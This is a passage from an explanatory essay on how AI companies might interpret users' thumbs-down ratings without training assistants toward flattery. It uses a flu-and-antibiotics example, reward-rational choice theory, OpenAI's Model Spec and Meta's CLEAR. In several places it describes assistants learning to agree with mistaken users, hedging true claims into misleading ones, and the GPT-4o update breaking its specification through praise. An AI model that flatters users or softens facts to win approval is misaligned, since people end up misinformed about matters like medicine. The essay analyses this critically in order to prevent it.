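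The standard also has to test whether a reply tells the user what they need to know, because a check for false claims alone would pass the evasive reply. This is practical for a question about flu and antibiotics, but much harder for one such as whether to forgive a brother, where no fact determines which replies should pass.

### Ratings outside the reward

If a company investigates thumbs-down presses but doesn't reward or penalise the assistant for them, the assistant has nothing to gain from pleasing people. A doctor, or a model with access to medical sources, would check the flu reply, find it correct and leave the fact unchanged. If the reply had been wrong, the checker's correction could be used in training. OpenAI's test set of conversations flagged for factual errors works in a similar way, since a checker judges the new answers.

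Thumbs-downs are a good guide to which replies to check. In the worked example with 10,000 replies, a reviewer who checks replies with a thumbs-down finds about 15 times as many faults as one who checks the same number at random. The company still needs some random checks to catch errors that users don't notice.

Investigating a thumbs-down is slow and costs money, and it discards some of what users know. For example, no medical source can establish that a correct reply was needlessly cold. Reviewers could judge the tone themselves, but that would substitute their taste for the users'.

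Applying a thumbs-down only to the user who gave it avoids that problem, because people know best how they like to be spoken to. If this user wants gentler corrections, the assistant can provide them without becoming gentler with someone who likes bluntness. The approach also suits complaints that make sense only for the person who made them, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found many of in chat logs. But it requires the company to link each thumbs-down to an account, which Anthropic, for one, avoids by separating feedback from the user's identity.

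Feedback stored as a personal preference can also do more damage than feedback used in a general reward if the company misreads it. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to a correction about the flu, and the company records that the user "dislikes being contradicted about medicine". The assistant would then stop correcting the person who holds the mistaken belief, and tests on other accounts would not reveal the problem.

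The four options are compatible, and a combination looks better than any one alone. The company could check the fact, adjust the tone for this user, and let ratings from many users influence general style among replies that meet the standard. An ordinary weighted reward is the hardest to defend, since it keeps replies truthful only while the weight on ratings happens to be low enough.

### Tone, length and the fact

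All of this depends on separating what a thumbs-down may change in a reply from what it should not. Here is a reasonable way to divide the flu reply.

| Part of the reply | For this user | For everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Change it | Change it if many users object and accuracy doesn't suffer |
| Length | Change it | As for tone |
| Explanation | Add or remove detail | As for tone |
| The fact that antibiotics don't work on flu | Keep it | Change it only if a check finds it wrong |
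| Advice on when to see a doctor | Reword it, but keep it | Change it only on medical grounds |

A kinder version might be: "I can see why you'd want antibiotics, but they only work on bacteria, and flu is a virus. Rest and fluids will help more." The user learns the same fact and better understands why it is true.

An assistant that learns to be gentle by adding "may" and "might" can change its claims while seeming to change only its tone. "Antibiotics may not be the best choice for flu" is more polite than "Antibiotics don't work on flu", but it suggests that they might help. The company could test for this by showing each version to people who don't know whether antibiotics treat flu, then asking them. If fewer people answer correctly after reading the gentler version, the softer wording has changed what readers take the claim to be.

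Order and emphasis can have the same effect. If the correction comes in the fourth paragraph, after sympathy and advice about fluids, some readers will never reach it.

### What the user was choosing between

Whether the press was about tone or about the fact depends on what the user would have preferred instead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general theory of feedback around this question. They wrote mainly about robots, but the idea applies to any system that learns from people. They treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people tend to choose the option whose outcome they value most:

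P(choice) = exp(β × value of its outcome) / Σ exp(β × value of each option's outcome)

The sum covers all the options the person had. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If two outcomes have values of 2 and 1, someone with a β of 1 chooses the better outcome 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 3 does so 95% of the time. A system can use Bayes' rule to infer what people probably value from what they chose.

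To use the theory, a designer has to work out which options the person had and what each would have led to. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping there to whatever it would have done next. The options are less obvious with praise and punishment. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations, and therefore interpret punishment as a preference for what the person had expected over what the robot did.

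On this interpretation, the user with flu preferred the reply they expected to the one they got. The assistant should learn to be kinder if they expected a kind correction, but it would learn to say something false if they expected it to agree. The thumbs-down is the same in both cases because the user never said which reply they expected.

The theory's version of praise and punishment has only two options, so the person always gives a verdict. A chat user can also stay silent, and usually does. To see how much that matters, suppose that 10% of an assistant's replies disappoint the user by 3 units of value and the rest are exactly what the user expected. Suppose also that pressing thumbs-down takes effort worth 7 units, and that β is 1. If the only options are to press or stay silent, the formula becomes

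P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(effort − disappointment))

This gives a 1.8% chance of a thumbs-down after a disappointing reply and a 0.09% chance after any other. The table compares the result with a survey in which users must choose thumbs-up or thumbs-down and neither takes any effort.

| Options | What the user did | Chance that the reply disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-up | 1% |
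| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Thumbs-down | 17% |
| Thumbs-down or silence | Silence | 9.8% |
| Thumbs-down or silence | Thumbs-down | 69% |

Before the user does anything, the chance that they are disappointed is 10%. A thumbs-up in the survey nearly rules out disappointment, while silence barely changes the estimate. A company that treated silence as a thumbs-up would greatly overestimate how happy its users are. A voluntary thumbs-down is much stronger evidence of disappointment than one in the survey, because users with no strong feelings rarely bother to give one. But a correct reply can also disappoint, as it did for the user with flu.

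Jeon and colleagues point out that a designer can be wrong about what a person's options are when nobody has written them down. Someone who doesn't know the button exists hasn't chosen not to press it, so their silence means even less than the table suggests.

An AI system can also learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to nudge it or tell it what to do, which suggests that stopping it was more fitting. A chat user who presses thumbs-down could usually have typed "That was rude" instead. They may have thought the problem was too big to fix with a comment, or typing may have been too much trouble. If the company offered only the button, the system could learn nothing from the lack of a comment.

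The theory has a more serious problem with the flu example. Choices reveal what people value only if they know what the options would lead to, and this user is mistaken about that. They want to recover, and they press because they believe antibiotics would help. The theory allows for mistakes, but only random ones that become less common as β rises. This mistake is not random, because everyone with the same belief has the same reason to press. Collecting more presses would therefore make a system more confident in the wrong conclusion.

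Jeon and colleagues accept that a system with a wrong model of people may end up with worse goals than a designer could have written by hand. They also suggest that designers of safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, may need to fix some constraints before the system adapts to its users. That suggestion is an argument for the minimum standard. A car should learn how briskly its owner likes to drive, but it should keep stopping at red lights even if the owner honks every time.

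### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, rests on five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that style can depend more on users' preferences, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. This leaves plenty of room for a thumbs-down to change the assistant's tone.

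In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. It also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because that risks paternalism. OpenAI instead wants the model to consider how the user might respond with more information or time to think. For example, the model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it.

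For the flu reply, this means explaining why antibiotics won't help and leaving the decision to the user. It doesn't justify agreeing with them or lecturing them until they give in.

The Spec also ranks instructions by authority, which limits what a thumbs-down can change. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) put guidelines at the lowest level, where context or a user's history can override them without an explicit request. Defaults, one level higher, give way only if a user or developer explicitly asks. Personalisation may not override anything above the guidelines. OpenAI separately commits ChatGPT to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which plausibly covers whether a drug treats an illness. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in the new version and the ranking essentially the same. Under these rules, a remembered thumbs-down could make the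 assistant gentler, but it could not justify withholding safety-critical information.

A thumbs-down does not fit easily into this ranking. The 2025 version defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with a sender, a recipient, content and some settings, but no field for a rating. A thumbs-down therefore carries no authority unless the company turns it into something the model can read, such as a stored memory. According to Newsroom America, the new version has a section on how memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's preferences. That section would cover a note that the user prefers gentle corrections.

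OpenAI must separately decide, before release, how much a thumbs-down should count in training. The passages on approval tell the model how to treat people, but they don't set a weight for ratings. This gap matters because training can undo a written principle. The Decoder reported that the February 2025 Spec already told the assistant not to be "a sponge that doles out praise". *SpecEval* (2025) cites the GPT-4o update, released two months later, as a case of a model breaking its developer's specification. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and a reward that favours behaviour contrary to it would be one reason.

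Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's equivalent document, a constitution for Claude. A rule that a thumbs-down may change tone but not safety-critical information is easy to write and test. An approach based on character depends more on Claude responding as an honest and considerate adviser would, which may work better in cases that nobody foresaw. But outsiders then have a harder time telling whether training on users' ratings has gradually changed that character. Both approaches require tests of the trained model, because reading either document can't show what the model has learned from the ratings.

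Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The flu example is fairly easy too. If the user had asked about a treatment on which doctors disagree, several answers should meet a standard of accuracy, and the company would have less reason to discount a thumbs-down from someone who found the reply too confident.

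### Whether discounting presses is paternalistic

A user could reasonably object that this lets a company overrule an adult who read the reply and rejected it, on the grounds that the reply was good for them. The company isn't neutral either, and could label any awkward complaint an "unwelcome truth", including justified complaints that its assistant is preachy, overcautious or wrong. Experts also make mistakes, and patients sometimes know things about their own illness that their doctors have missed. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI itself aimed to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible.

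Much of the objection disappears once the company separates an instruction from a claim about the world. Users have every right to decide how the assistant talks to them, and a thumbs-down can be binding on that. But neither the user nor the company can decide whether antibiotics cure flu. If the company treated the thumbs-down as evidence on that question, it would change the answer for thousands of other people with flu, who never agreed to let a stranger decide what they are told about medicine. Respect for users' autonomy is therefore also a reason not to let one person's rejection change the answer for everyone.

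Meta's *CLEAR* shows people the interests that Instagram and Facebook have inferred about them. When someone rejects an interest, Meta stores the rejection separately from the system's own guesses. The rejection takes priority over later guesses until the user changes it, and Meta never applies it to anyone else. A chat assistant could keep a similar list of preferences, such as "correct me gently". Letting the user read and edit the list would also answer the worry about a system that privately decides what someone wants.

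In a randomised test of *CLEAR*, Meta kept its existing filter and also moved down ordinary recommendations that resembled a rejected interest. Rejected interests then reappeared on the same day 11.8% less often, which means that the filter alone had let through some material users had told the system not to show.

Some cases remain difficult under this distinction. A user might tell the assistant never to correct their medical beliefs. The assistant could reasonably stop volunteering corrections about minor matters. But if the user then asks whether antibiotics will cure their flu, answering "yes" would be a lie, whatever style the user prefers. The assistant has even more reason to speak up if the user plans to give the antibiotics to a child, who has not agreed to the instruction. One thumbs-down is far too little evidence of such a sweeping instruction, so the company should wait for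 the user to state it in words.

To address the suspicion that companies will dismiss justified complaints, reviewers could check a mix of replies with and without a thumbs-down, without knowing which are which. If they find the rejected replies accurate, the company has good reason not to change their factual content. A company that discounts complaints without checking can fairly be called paternalistic.

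### Asking for the reason

The simplest way to find out what a thumbs-down meant is to ask the user. *CLEAR* shows how much a rejection can leave unexplained. Users said about 88.5% of the interests it displayed were accurate. Most rejections concerned things that people had viewed without being interested or had liked only for a while, and in 21% of rejections the user had no interest. A designer who assumed that every rejection meant the system was wrong about what people watched would try to fix the wrong part of the system.

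When users rejected an interest Meta had inferred about them, Meta removed it whatever their reason, but the right response to a thumbs-down in chat depends on the reason. "Too blunt" calls for a gentler version, "too long" for a shorter one, and "this is wrong" for checking the answer. Knowing the reason is therefore more useful in chat.

Many users also find it harder to explain what is wrong with a chat reply, which may contain ten claims as well as a tone, than to decide whether a short label for an inferred interest, such as "reality TV", fits them. The user with flu may sincerely choose "this is wrong" because they believe that antibiotics work. That answer is harmless if it leads to a check, because the checker will find the reply correct, but harmful if the company adds it to its training data as a label for a factual error.

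Few people will answer a question that takes them away from what they were doing. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks questions inside YouTube Shorts. If someone watches several clips of video games and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a rule to avoid video games, which the person can accept or ignore. It also asks about borderline videos to learn how broadly a rule should apply. In a ten-day trial, eight people used this version, and seven used one where they had to open a separate page to set or change their rules.

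People who got questions in the feed refined their rules 11.5 times on average, and 73 of their 92 refinements happened in the feed. The seven people without these questions made only one refinement in total, an average of 0.14 each, and one person forgot that the system existed. Participants became less likely to reject the prompts as the sessions went on, and they found the two versions equally easy to use.

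The trial is encouraging evidence that people will answer questions, but weaker evidence that their answers reduce unwanted material. The version with questions showed people far more of what they had asked to see, 49% of the feed compared with 20%. Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in the amount of material people had asked to avoid. The researchers also recruited only a few participants, through personal contacts, and paid each of them $80, so ordinary users might ignore many more of the questions.

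One advantage of the design is that a dislike changes nothing until the person confirms what they meant by it. A chat assistant could do the same after a thumbs-down by asking "Should I be gentler when I correct you?" and saving the preference only if the user agrees. Barua and colleagues aim for what they call reflective preferences, which people form by considering their goals rather than reacting in the moment. Someone annoyed by a correction may, on reflection, want the assistant to keep correcting them.

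Companies also have to choose when to ask, since asking after every thumbs-down would annoy people and might discourage them from using the button. Jeon and colleagues propose choosing the kind of feedback expected to reduce the system's uncertainty most, taking into account how much of people's time it takes. In their experiments, demonstrations were most useful at first, when the system knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine adjustments. By the same logic, an assistant has little reason to ask about a thumbs-down on a reply that is obviously three times too long. It has good reason to ask when the reply was accurate and the topic serious, because a complaint about tone and a complaint about the fact call for opposite responses.

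A comparison may work better than a question in such cases. After the thumbs-down, the assistant could show two new versions of the correction, one brief and one with a kind explanation, along with a button for "I think this is wrong". The user's choice shows which style they prefer, and the company can safely learn from it because both versions are true. The button sends the disputed claim to a checker. Unlike the original thumbs-down, neither response rewards the assistant for telling the user that antibiotics cure flu.
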